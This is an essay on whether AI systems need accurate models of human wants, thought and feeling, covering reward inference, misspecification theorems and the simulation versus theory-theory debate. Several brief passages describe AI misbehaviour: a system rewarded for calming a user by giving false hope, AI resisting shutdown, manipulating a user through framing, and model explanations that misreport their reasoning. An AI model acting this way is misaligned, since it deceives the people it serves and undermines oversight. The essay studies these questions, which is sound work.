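# Do AI Systems Need Accurate Models of Human Thought and Experience, and Must They Mimic Humans to Have Them?

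## What it means to model a person and to mimic one

AI systems that deal with people have to anticipate them. A chatbot has to infer what its user wants to know, and a self-driving car has to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Researchers disagree about how good such predictions must be for a system to be useful and safe, and about how a machine can make good ones. Some think understanding people requires a mind that works much like a human one. Others think a system can predict people well even if it resembles them very little, and a few would prefer systems that contain hardly any information about people. Much of the confusion comes from the word "human-like", which has several meanings that a single example can distinguish.

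### A daughter's question

A woman uploads her father's scan report to an AI assistant and asks what it means. The report shows cancer that has spread to his liver and bones, and he probably has a few months to live. Nobody has told the family this. The assistant has to decide whether to state the prognosis, whether to ask first what the doctors have said, which words to use and when to stop.

Similar situations already occur. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* (2026) found that patients gave chatbots screenshots of their reports to interpret before any clinician had explained the results. Clinicians may use the technology too. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026) tested such drafts for end-of-life care, though only with written scenarios and at a single centre.

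The assistant could draw on a record of what people say in such conversations. One research project, which *SOMTimeS* describes, transcribed palliative care consultations with 231 hospitalised people with advanced cancer, their families and 54 clinicians. In *A general model of conversational dynamics*, Clarfeld, Gramling and colleagues (2021) discarded every word of that record and noted only whether each speaking turn was short (up to seven words) or long (eight or more). Then they counted how often a short or long turn followed each of the eight possible runs of three turns, which gives sixteen possible transitions. Even in a model that kept so little of the record, the patterns differed between conversations in which the patient audibly expressed anger or fear and those in which the patient did not.

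A language model, a program trained to predict text, has learned from a far larger record. In *Can ChatGPT Help General Practitioners Become Acquainted with Conversations About Dying?* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, simulate a doctor's talk with a man dying at home. The simulated conversation followed almost all the recommendations of a published guide, but never used a word such as "dying" or "death" and left out the patient's culture and religion. One simulated case cannot show whether the avoidance came from the way people talk or from something else in the model's training.

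A theory of grief would help in a different way, by predicting how people respond in situations that no transcript contains, though the predictions depend heavily on the theory. An assistant that used Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages, the best-known theory, would expect denial now and anger later. *Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Bereavement* (2026) reports the criticism that stage models force a fixed order on a process that has none, and *Neurobiology of Pet Loss Grief* (2026) states that the Kübler-Ross framework lacks empirical support. The dual process model of Stroebe and Schut describes healthy grieving as moving back and forth between attending to the loss and attending to the rest of life. An assistant that used this model would not mistake a sudden question about hospital parking for indifference. For the months after the death, it might draw on *Grieving as a Form of Learning*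 (O'Connor and Seeley, 2021), which proposes that a lasting sense of the loved one as always there conflicts with the memory of the death, which may be why grieving takes so long.

Designers could go further and build a process that works the way a grieving mind does, then run it on the daughter's situation. *Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sketches one. In its design, the component that represents a loved individual has a strong positive value, which experience keeps reinforcing. After a loss, the reinforcement stops. The system raises its arousal and spends resources trying to maintain the value, which slowly decays anyway. The paper uses this cycle to explain the Kübler-Ross stages, so it inherits their weakness, because a copied process can only be as accurate as the account of people it was copied from.

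Or the assistant could draw on grief of its own, like a friend who remembers how she felt when her own father died. In a passage that The Marginalian (2022) reprints, O'Connor distinguishes grief, "the intense emotion that crashes over you like a wave", from grieving, the long adjustment during which that emotion recurs. A machine might conceivably go through something like the adjustment without feeling the emotion.

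### Human models and kinds of mimicry

A *human model* is any part of an AI system that predicts or represents what people do, think, want or feel. Its target can be behaviour (whether the daughter will close the window), thought (whether she takes "palliative" to mean that a cure is under way) or experience (what it is like for her to read that word). The model of turn lengths targets only behaviour.

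Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, use the term about as broadly. They warn that human models capture stand-ins for what people want, such as what they approve of after a quick look, rather than what they want on reflection. For example, the daughter may give a soothing reply five stars and regret a month later that nobody spoke to her plainly.

Mimicry concerns how the system itself behaves or works. *Output mimicry* means producing the words or actions a person would produce, by any internal process. *Process mimicry* means reaching those outputs through internal steps that resemble human ones. *Shared experience* means having the same feelings or sensations as a person, rather than only representing them. A system can model people without any of these. For example, an actuary's life table predicts when people will die, but it doesn't act, think or feel as they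 do.

Output mimicry is hard to define when the copy is imperfect. In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, but otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail exactly as the person does. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because the person never succeeds slowly, even though slow success is what the trainer wants. By the same measures, an assistant that lacks a good nurse's tact might come closest to human conversation when its replies are clumsiest.

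Process mimicry is hard to judge because the answer depends on the level of description. Two systems may share no circuitry and still both form beliefs, compare plans and pick one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at the AI company Anthropic, discusses this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He would judge human-likeness by the behaviour of the whole system, whatever its circuits do, so his use of "human-like" is closer to output mimicry than to process mimicry.

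### Why one likeness does not guarantee another

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that the right outputs do not guarantee the right process. He imagines programmers who write down every conversation that people could type within an hour and in which one party's replies make sense. The list is finite, though far too long to write in practice. A machine then searches it for entries that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The programmers could even choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, and it could console the daughter for an hour without any step that amounted to considering her. Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

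Block's argument is about what is possible, not what training is likely to produce. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that if a flexible system biased toward simple solutions learns to imitate human decisions, it should arrive at a good approximation of the process behind them, including planning. This is plausible because a short procedure can generate outputs that would take an enormous list to store. Both arguments can hold, since training may tend to produce a matching process even though matching outputs do not prove one.

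An unfamiliar process also does not show that there is no thought. Block also imagines Martians whose films and journals we enjoy and whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He writes that denying them intelligence on that ground would be "crude human chauvinism".

Philosophers dispute whether the right process would bring experience with it. Functionalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, holds that the role a mental state plays in a system determines what kind of state it is, whatever the system is made of. If that is true of feelings, a machine that reproduced every relevant role of grief would grieve. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block objects that the doctrine attributes minds to too many things, a fault he calls "liberalism". For instance, it would attribute a mind to a body that acts like a person only because a network of tiny agents inside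 it simulates a person's organisation.

The same gaps appear in a current dispute over whether language models have emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described what they found as functional emotions. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, reply that this confuses the outputs of emotional processing with the process itself, which in people reorganises attention and motivation. They treat conscious feeling as separate from both. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear and attribute it to the user or to a character in a story, so the representation alone does not make the fear the model's own.

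Having an experience does not guarantee the matching output either. Block recalls Hilary Putnam's "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and perfect pretenders, who act as if they are in pain but feel none. The daughter's brother may be grieving without sounding sad.

### How training shapes the result

How an AI assistant resembles people depends largely on how developers train it. In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, most of which people wrote. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the text that actually came next. Carlsmith argues that this plausibly gives models many human-like concepts early on, including honesty and helpfulness, though a system can have the concept of honesty without any motive to be honest.

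*Post-training* shapes a pretrained model's behaviour through examples, human ratings or rewards for success. It turns a program that continues any text into an assistant that answers questions. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language companion to the study of Claude, modern training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits.

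*Imitation learning* trains a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour. In its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, the system learns from pairs of a situation and what a person did in it. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, uses the term much more broadly than researchers usually do, to include translation systems, which copy translators, and object recognition systems, which copy the people who labelled the pictures.

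*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by scoring the actions it tries and making those that earn the most reward more likely. In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, Broekens (2018) proposes that all emotions are manifestations of reward processing. On that view, an artificial learner might share part of the process with a grieving person. However, the method does not require human-like steps. A system rewarded for calming the user can earn that reward as easily by giving false hope as by offering sympathy.

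A case is *out of distribution* when it is unlike the cases a system was trained on. Suppose the daughter's family expects the eldest son to hear bad news before anyone else, but every training conversation comes from hospitals that tell the patient first. Two assistants that agreed on all the training cases may respond differently here if one learned the usual wording and the other learned something about why people want bad news told in a certain order. We can't tell which assistant is which from a good score on familiar cases.

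### The two questions

How accurate a model of a person must be depends on what the system does with it and how serious a mistake would be. It may also depend on which aspect of the person is being modeled. The assistant may need to predict that the daughter will want time, without needing to represent what the waiting is like for her. Much technical work models only what people want. It uses *reward inference*, which means working out what a person wants from their choices, often with the assumption of *noisy rationality*, that people choose better options more often but make random errors.

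Does that accuracy require mimicry, and if so, what kind? Human processes don't guarantee accuracy even in humans. A woman who mourned a beloved father may badly misread someone whose father left when they were six. A system without such processes might still do worse.

The most demanding position is that an accurate model is necessary and that only process mimicry can supply it. Its supporters can appeal to *simulation theory*, the view that we understand others by running our own mental processes on their situation. A stronger version of the position also requires shared experience. Others may agree that accuracy is necessary but expect output mimicry to be enough, reasoning that a system that predicts human words well must have modelled much of what lies behind them.

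People who favour explicit knowledge about minds hope that AI can model humans accurately without mimicking them. This fits *theory-theory*, the view that we understand others by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) argue that AI should complement people rather than replicate them, and that to work with us it needs "theories of our minds", including our cognitive strengths and weaknesses. They oppose replication partly on moral grounds, because a machine with a human-like psychology could suffer.

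Carlsmith requires less human likeness in an AI's motives. He wants AI that follows instructions without going rogue, for example by resisting shutdown, and he thinks an AI whose motives are strange by human standards could still do this. He points out that image classifiers make some mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough to use, even on unfamiliar pictures. He concedes that strange motives make a system's behavior harder for people to predict.

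Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on systems that do not model people at all. Such a system might prove theorems but would be of little use to the daughter. They do not consider their arguments decisive, but they see little merit in a compromise. They think developers should model people very well if doing so is a good idea, and otherwise not do it.

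## Why a system that serves people may need an accurate model of them

People seldom say everything they want, so a system that serves them has to infer some of it from what they do. To do that, it needs an assumption about how wants lead to choices. If the assumption is wrong, the system can observe a person for years, predict her choices perfectly and still aim at the opposite of what she wants.

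### Inferring wants from choices

The usual assumption, noisy rationality, has an exact form. Let R(A) and R(B) be the values that a person places on two options. She chooses A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (R(A) − R(B))))

where b measures how reliably she picks what she values more. If b is 0, she chooses at random, and if b is very large, she nearly always takes the better option. If b is 1, she takes an option worth one unit more 73% of the time. Reward inference runs the formula backwards: an observer counts her choices and looks for the values that make those counts most likely.

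Suppose a woman values salad one unit above cake and b is 1. If nothing else affected her choice, she would order salad 73% of the time. But at the counter, temptation adds 2 to the cake, which puts it 1 ahead, so she orders cake 73% of the time. An observer who ignores temptation concludes that cake is worth 1 more to her, when it is actually worth 1 less. Watching her order a thousand more lunches would only make the observer more confident in this mistake. The mistaken account predicts her orders at this counter as well as the true one does, but relying on it elsewhere would serve her badly, for example if an assistant used it to plan her groceries.

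An observer who knows about the temptation can subtract it and recover the right answer, and a rough estimate may be good enough. If the observer thinks temptation adds 1.5, salad correctly comes out ahead, though the margin of 0.5 is wrong. If the estimate is below 1, cake comes out ahead. Mistakes about b do less harm. An observer who believed that b was 2 would halve the gap between the two foods but still rank them in the same order.

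Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this kind of mistake on simulated people with various irrationalities. They compared an observer that knew each person's irrationality with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed the observer's inferences far more than the irrationalities themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further off. The mistaken observer infers that the near reward is worth almost as much as the larger one.

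They also found that irrationality sometimes helps an observer who understands it, and the formula suggests why. A perfectly reliable person would order salad every day whether she liked it slightly more or far more, so an observer couldn't tell from her orders how strongly she preferred it. If she erred 27% of the time, the observer could use the formula to estimate the strength of her preference.

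### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors

Without further assumptions, the observer cannot learn about the temptation from the same record of lunches, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents her wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. They then assume the observer knows what she does in every situation. Even so, every possible reward function fits her behaviour, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and always produces that behaviour. Whatever the observer does on her behalf, the loss is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

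Scientists usually resolve such ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. One very short explanation is that the woman wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. Another is that at each moment she wants exactly what she does, and gets it. A third, equally short, is that she hates whatever she does and reliably picks the worst option. Each of these takes little more than a description of her behaviour, which every complete explanation must include anyway. An explanation that reverses all her true wants, and has her planner satisfy them as little as possible, is also about as short as the true one.

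The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each choice. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. They offer the claim about length as a conjecture, since nobody can define "sensible" precisely enough to prove it. The formal part of their argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true explanation was one character long.

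Christiano makes a similar point less formally in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. He still sees no general way to extract even a rough account of what that person wants. To choose better than she does, the system needs a model of her mistakes, and a model can predict her mistakes perfectly without identifying them as mistakes.

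These arguments matter for output mimicry because a perfect mimic of the woman would have exactly the information that Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer. It could place every order she would without containing any information about which ones she would regret.

Yet people regularly judge one another's wants, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. For instance, we might assume that the lunch she orders the evening before is better evidence of her wants than the one she grabs when hungry. No record of her lunches could establish this, but anyone who assumes it can learn about her wants from the record. The theorem leaves open how a machine should get such assumptions. Designers could write them in, or the machine could learn them from human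 text. It could also ask people what they want, but it would then have to assume something about how their answers relate to their wants.

### When a small error stays small

Every model of people will contain some errors, so it matters how quickly the damage grows with the error. In the salad example, the observer's model left out temptation and was badly wrong. Even given the woman's true values, it would predict that she takes cake at 27% of lunches, when she actually takes it at 73%. If temptation added only 0.1, she would take cake at 29% of lunches, and the observer would infer that she values salad 0.9 more than cake, when the true difference is 1. A small error in the model would then lead to a small error about what she wants.

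Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked when this holds in general. Their first theorem shows that when actions vary continuously, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose values the observer gets badly wrong. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers numbers near 0 but has a fixation with a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the fixation hardly changes her overall pattern of choices. The observer sees only one choice, which falls inside the interval, and concludes that she likes numbers near 1. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias would have to affect exactly the choices the observer happens to see.

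Their second theorem limits the observer's average error under a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as one value rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Under this condition, the average squared error in the inferred values is at most 2/c times the model's error, so a better model lowers the limit. Here c measures how sharply the likelihood of her choices depends on her values, and the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The condition does not always hold. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid on which moving up is the best choice when a reward is low or high, but not when it is in between. They warn that anyone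 who relied on the theorem in such a case could make a disastrous inference without knowing it.

Even where the guarantee applies, it can be too loose to be useful. For example, these models represent patience by a *discount rate*. At a rate of 0.98, a reward loses 2% of its value with each step of delay. Hong and colleagues prove that the model's error is at most proportional to the error in this rate, but the multiplier is very large for patient people. On a grid like theirs, with five possible moves and a top reward of 3, mistaking 0.97 for 0.98 limits the divergence only to 500 or less, which rules out almost nothing.

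Their experiments were more encouraging. They simulated people who overestimated their control over events or cared too much about the near future, and the inferred values became less accurate only gradually as the biases grew. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a craft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled play, then moved the observer's model towards that program step by step. As the model improved, so did the observer's estimate of where the players were trying to land. This was an easy test, though, because the observer had to infer only one number and its model moved straight towards the truth, whereas a real advance in psychology might correct one bias and leave another in place.

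Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter test, asking which errors still leave the observer with exactly the right view of what would be best for the person. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour.) Noisy rationality passes this test for anyone who takes every option some of the time and the best option most often. In the salad example, the observer therefore still recommends salad if temptation adds less than 1, because salad remains her most frequent choice. If the observer must also rank all the inferior plans correctly, noisy rationality tolerates only a wrong value of b. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no errors. None of the standard models can guarantee an exact answer if the discount rate is wrong, but Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct rate would give a nearly correct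 answer.

Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that nothing guarantees this. They measured how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all plans identically. The inferred reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which they describe as nearly orthogonal, no matter how close the assumed discount rate is to the true rate.

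To see how this can happen, suppose a person receives 980 for entering a room and pays 1,000 when she leaves on the next step. At a discount rate of 0.98, the later payment is worth 980 now, so the two payments cancel out and give her no reason to enter. An observer who assumes that rate will find no evidence in her behaviour for or against such a scheme. But if her true rate is 0.97, the later payment costs her only 970 in present terms, and entering the room is worth 10 to her. If the payments were a thousand times larger, that difference would outweigh everything else she cared about. The same kind of problem arises when the observer is slightly wrong about what her actions lead to.

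The two teams disagree partly because they measure error differently. Suppose one person values salad 0.02 above cake and orders it 50.5% of the time, while another values cake 0.02 above salad and orders salad 49.5% of the time. Hong and colleagues' measure treats these people as nearly the same because their values are numerically close, while Skalse and Abate's treats them as complete opposites because they rank the options in opposite ways. Hong and colleagues' measure seems more sensible for one lunch, since choosing the wrong dish loses only 0.02 in value. Skalse and Abate's is more informative if a system will use the inferred ranking to make decisions with much more at stake.

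So small errors tend to stay small when different wants produce clearly different behaviour and the observer already knows roughly what the person might want, as in the landing game. They can become large when very different wants lead to almost the same behaviour, or when a system applies what it inferred in one setting to another where actions have different consequences. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might restore some guarantees by restricting the reward functions a system considers, provided the true one is still among them. Their theorems describe what nobody can guarantee and do not estimate how often real systems fail.

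More recent work suggests that models of people are often wrong in form as well as in detail. Researchers who model moral choices often assume that people add up weighted considerations. But Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite interviews from 2025 in which many people described using cut-off rules. A doctor might, for example, never give a kidney to a patient with less than a year to live, and otherwise weigh waiting time against life expectancy. A score that adds years of waiting to twice the expected years of survival might match her decisions about nearly all ordinary patients. But it would give 13 to a patient who has waited 12 years and will probably live six months, and only 11 to one who has waited three years and will live four, even though the doctor would rule out the first patient.

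### Extending human concepts to new cases

A system may also need to know what people would think about situations that nobody has faced. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith argues that AI will face many such situations, and that handling them well depends partly on philosophy. To work out what counts as knowledge or as a right action, philosophers propose a general account and test it on unusual cases. If the account conflicts with their intuitions, they revise one or the other until the two agree. Carlsmith compares this to generalising out of distribution, with familiar cases as the training data.

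He calls the philosophy he wants "human-like" rather than "correct" because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, people who broadly share values could still extend them differently to the question of whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. They may care a great deal that an AI extends their values the way they would, even if they can't describe that way themselves.

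Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Most people agree that brainwashing is manipulative, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric is. He expects advanced AI to predict and influence people's reactions far better than parents can with their children or advertisers with their customers. Suppose the daughter from the hospital example asks the assistant whether her father should have more chemotherapy. The assistant has to mention either the extra weeks of life or the nausea first, and it can tell that she will favour treatment if it starts with the extra weeks and hospice care if it starts with the nausea. Asking her which order she prefers may not help, because the wording of that question could also determine her answer. In other cases, Carlsmith says, there may be no time to ask, or the situation may be too complicated for a person to understand.

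This difficulty arises partly because the assistant has an accurate model of the daughter's behaviour. An assistant that could not foresee her reactions would not be choosing her answer for her. The better a system predicts people, the more it needs to know what they would count as manipulation if they thought about it carefully.

Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to use it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to gain the capability eventually, since they will understand how people reason, but he thinks the disposition will be harder to instill. A system does not obviously need to work like a human mind to know how humans would extend a concept, so the capability might come from an accurate model of people without mimicking how they think. However, Carlsmith suggests that teaching the disposition may be more like raising someone in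 a culture than like teaching mathematics.

He also thinks it is easy to exaggerate how much philosophy AI safety requires. It takes no subtle reasoning to see that an AI should not kill everyone or lie about its motives. Many philosophical mistakes do little lasting harm, and a system that is unsure can often ask. An AI whose idea of honesty differs slightly from the human one could still be honest in all the cases that matter, which fits his view that a safe AI doesn't need fully human motives. But he considers manipulation more urgent than most other hard questions, because people will be talking to persuasive systems while still using them to do the research.

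In a comment below the essay, one reader objects that Carlsmith underestimates the difficulty. The reader argues that human ratings may not be safe to rely on when a much more capable system optimises for them, and that human philosophies disagree so much that many must be wrong. Developers would then have to impose one tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce the whole mixture. Carlsmith regards this second problem as a version of the familiar question of whose values an AI should serve. He may be right, but then there is no single "human" philosophy for a model to represent accurately. He agrees that philosophy, especially ethics, is unusually hard to evaluate, because no experiment shows which answer is right.

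### Whether matching people's judgments is enough

Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers should develop AI that does more than accurately predict what people would decide. It should reason as its users would if they had enough time and information, and report this reasoning truthfully. They claim that some people and institutions may not trust any other kind of AI to act for them when the stakes are high, though they don't claim that this kind is always better. A doctor who has to let a machine allocate kidneys might want it to decide as she would when calm and rested, even if a less familiar method were equally accurate.

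Keswani and colleagues tested whether people want this by surveying 150 Americans about three imaginary systems. One could not explain its decisions. Another explained them truthfully but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign, and the third explained them truthfully and reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. The researchers asked participants to assume that all three were equally accurate. About 87% could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-like system. A statistically significant majority preferred it in five of 16 areas, including moral advice, bail decisions and military targeting, but few cared which system predicted the weather.

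The survey is weaker evidence than the 87% suggests. People can easily imagine one situation in which almost anything would be preferable, and "thoughtful" and "informed" are more flattering words than "foreign". The survey also measured what people say they want, so it could not show whether they would be better served. The paper also reviews more specific evidence. Military medics said they would let a colleague with a different tolerance for personal risk make triage decisions for them, within limits. But medics who ignore group membership when choosing whom to treat often refused to delegate to a colleague who favoured his own group. This suggests that people mind some differences in reasoning much more than others.

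The opposing view is that a system only needs to reach the right judgments. Keswani and colleagues quote researchers who hold that "trust in AI should be primarily based on its objective performance". On this view, how a system chooses a kidney recipient doesn't matter if it chooses well. Others worry that forcing a machine to reason like a person would make it less accurate. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important things, but they see no reason in principle why human-like reasoning should reduce it. They also think asking people for their reasons could let a system learn from fewer examples.

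Nobody can test a system's judgments in every possible case, so its reasoning matters. If its judgments matched a person's in every case, its reasoning would hardly matter to the outcome, though some people might still care about it for moral reasons. The kidney score agreed with the doctor about ordinary patients but failed on an unusual one, and someone who knew that the doctor used a cut-off could have predicted the failure. Similar reasoning is therefore useful evidence about untested cases, but only if we can check it. Keswani and colleagues cite findings that the step-by-step explanations of language models often differ from the computations that produced the answer. A designer who knows about the cut-off could also add it to a system that otherwise reasons in an unfamiliar way, which would fix this error without making the rest of the system think like a doctor.

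Giving a system human-like reasoning also brings back the problem of distinguishing what people want from the mistakes they make. Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. A system that copied how she decides would copy that habit. They suggest showing her the conflict and asking whether she would rather change the model or her decision.

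## The argument that understanding people requires thinking as they do

Someone who knows how a doctor reasons can often predict her decisions in cases that nobody has tested. Some people argue further that only a system that reasons as she does could predict her accurately. Since 1986, philosophers and psychologists have debated how people understand each other, and that debate provides the best support for this view. The debate was not about machines, so applying it to AI requires some extra premises.

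### Two ways to predict Maxi

In a well-known experiment with children, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to the cupboard. Adults easily predict that Maxi will look in the box when he comes back, but it is less clear how they do it.

Simulation theorists think that adults use their own minds as models of Maxi's. Gordon (1986), in *Folk psychology as simulation*, proposed that we can run our ordinary decision-making on beliefs and desires that we only pretend to have. An adult sets aside her knowledge that the chocolate is in the cupboard, pretends to believe that it is in the box and to want it, and decides what to do as she would for herself. She decides to open the box. Because she has disconnected the process from her muscles, she does not act on the decision but treats it as a prediction about Maxi.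 She may do all this without noticing, and she never needs a general rule about how people behave.

The philosopher Jane Heal reached a similar view in the same year. *Replication and Functionalism* (Heal, 2003, a reprint of the original essay) contrasts two strategies for understanding people. On the "functional" strategy, we view people as we view "stars, clouds or geological formations", and guess what is going on inside them from what they do. Heal finds it much more plausible that we use a "replicative" strategy, in which we go through the other person's thinking ourselves.

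The fullest statement of the theory is Alvin Goldman's book *Simulating Minds* (2006). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) divides his account into three stages. The adult first produces the pretend decision, then looks inward and recognises it as a decision, and finally attributes it to Maxi. Gordon thinks she doesn't need to look inward, because once she imagines being Maxi, whatever seems true to her in that role is what Maxi believes.

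Theory-theorists think that adults apply general rules instead. One rule might be that people who put something away, and get no sign that it has moved, believe it is still there. Another might be that people who want a result, and believe an action will bring it about, will decide to take that action, other things being equal. Maxi put the chocolate in the box, saw nobody move it and wants it, so he will go to the box. Most people could not state these rules, just as they cannot state most of the grammar they follow. Theory-theorists disagree about whether children work the rules out from evidence, as scientists do, or are born with many of them.

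Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, compare the two methods to two ways of predicting how a new plane will fly. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, or she can test a model of the plane in a wind tunnel. Imagining the test would not help her unless she already knew a lot about planes, because she would have no real model to watch. But when she imagines another person, she can use her own mind as a real model.

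Stich and Nichols defend theory-theory, but they count as a "theory" any stored body of information about how people work, even if it consists only of connection strengths in a neural network that nobody could translate into sentences. In this sense, a program that had learned to predict people from examples would have a theory of them.

### Evidence from children, patients and students

Children under about four usually say that Maxi will look in the cupboard, where the chocolate really is. Gordon took this to support simulation, since a child who could not yet pretend to believe something false would have to make Maxi's decision using her own beliefs. Adults make milder versions of the same mistake. For example, they tend to assume that other people know what they know, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Goldman explains such *egocentric errors* by saying that it takes effort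 for a simulator to keep her own beliefs and preferences out of the pretence, and she fails to exclude some of them.

Stich and Nichols reply that theory-theory explains the children's mistake equally well. A child may learn how wants and beliefs lead to actions before she learns where beliefs come from, and until then she may assume that everyone believes what is true. They also point out that the younger children do not want Maxi's chocolate themselves. If these children are simulating, they can already pretend to have his desire but not his belief, a difference that simulation theory allows for but gives no reason to expect.

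Stich and Nichols think a different experiment counts against simulation. A child and her companion looked into a container and saw that it held only chocolate nuts. The experimenter then moved one nut into a bag where the companion could not see it, but told the companion about the move. When four-year-olds were in the companion's position themselves, they worked out that the bag held a chocolate nut. But when asked about the companion, most said she did not know what was in the bag. If they had simulated her, they should have credited her with the conclusion they would have reached themselves. Stich and Nichols suggest that children of this age have learned that people gain knowledge by seeing, but not yet that they also gain it by reasoning.

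Later experiments made the evidence from children harder to interpret. In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants looked longer when an actor searched for a toy in the place it had moved to, rather than where she had last seen it. This suggests that infants are sensitive to false beliefs years before they can answer the question about Maxi. Goldman and a colleague responded that the infants may imagine the world as the actor sees it, without judging what she believes.

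Simulation theorists have stronger evidence from people who have lost the capacity for an emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman and Sripada collected cases in which people who had trouble producing an emotion also had trouble recognising it in faces. The encyclopedia describes disgust most fully. Wicker and colleagues scanned volunteers while they inhaled foul smells and while they watched disgusted faces, and the same part of the brain, the left anterior insula, responded to both. People with Huntington's disease, which damages this system among others, have difficulty both feeling disgust and seeing it in faces, though they can still see well and know what disgust is.

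If recognising disgust in a face took only good eyesight and knowledge about disgust, these patients should be able to do it. So people probably use their own disgust to read disgusted faces. But the same patients can still tell from other things they see that someone is disgusted, so Barlassina concluded that people use both simulation and theory. This second finding matters more for machines, because it shows that a mind can sometimes identify a feeling in another person without the ordinary ability to produce it. It doesn't show whether such a mind would know what disgust is like.

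Stich and Nichols's most general objection is that quirks of human decision-making often surprise us, which they shouldn't if we predict people by simulating them. A simulation should reproduce even quirks we have never noticed, just as a model plane in a wind tunnel will shake at a certain speed whether or not the engineer knows why. In one experiment, people who were handed a $1 lottery ticket by a seller later sold it back for $1.96 on average, while people who had picked their own ticket wanted $8.67. When Stich described the set-up to several large classes, almost no student predicted this result. In another experiment, shoppers strongly preferred the rightmost of several identical garments, and virtually all of them denied that position had influenced them.

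A simulation theorist could answer that the students supplied the wrong inputs. Someone who imagines choosing a ticket may leave out whatever makes a real chooser value it. That would explain the surprise, but it would also mean simulation is accurate only when the simulator already knows what to imagine.

### Combining simulation and theory

By 2017, when the encyclopedia's entry was last revised, most researchers believed that people use both methods, but nobody had established which method people use for what. Some hybrid accounts make theory central and add simulation where it helps, while others do the reverse. Heal, for instance, thinks that we simulate the steps that make rational sense and use theory for the rest. We can predict that a friend who wants sushi will phone the sushi restaurant by imagining that we want sushi and thinking about how to get some, but to predict how she will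 feel after taking an unfamiliar drug, we need to know what the drug does.

Even applying a rule may involve some simulation. Suppose our rule is that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar. If we know he has just found one, we can infer, without imagining anything, that he is happy. But if the dollar fell out of the pocket of a friend who is now crying about losing it, the rule is probably wrong, and we may notice this only by imagining ourselves in Jimmy's place.

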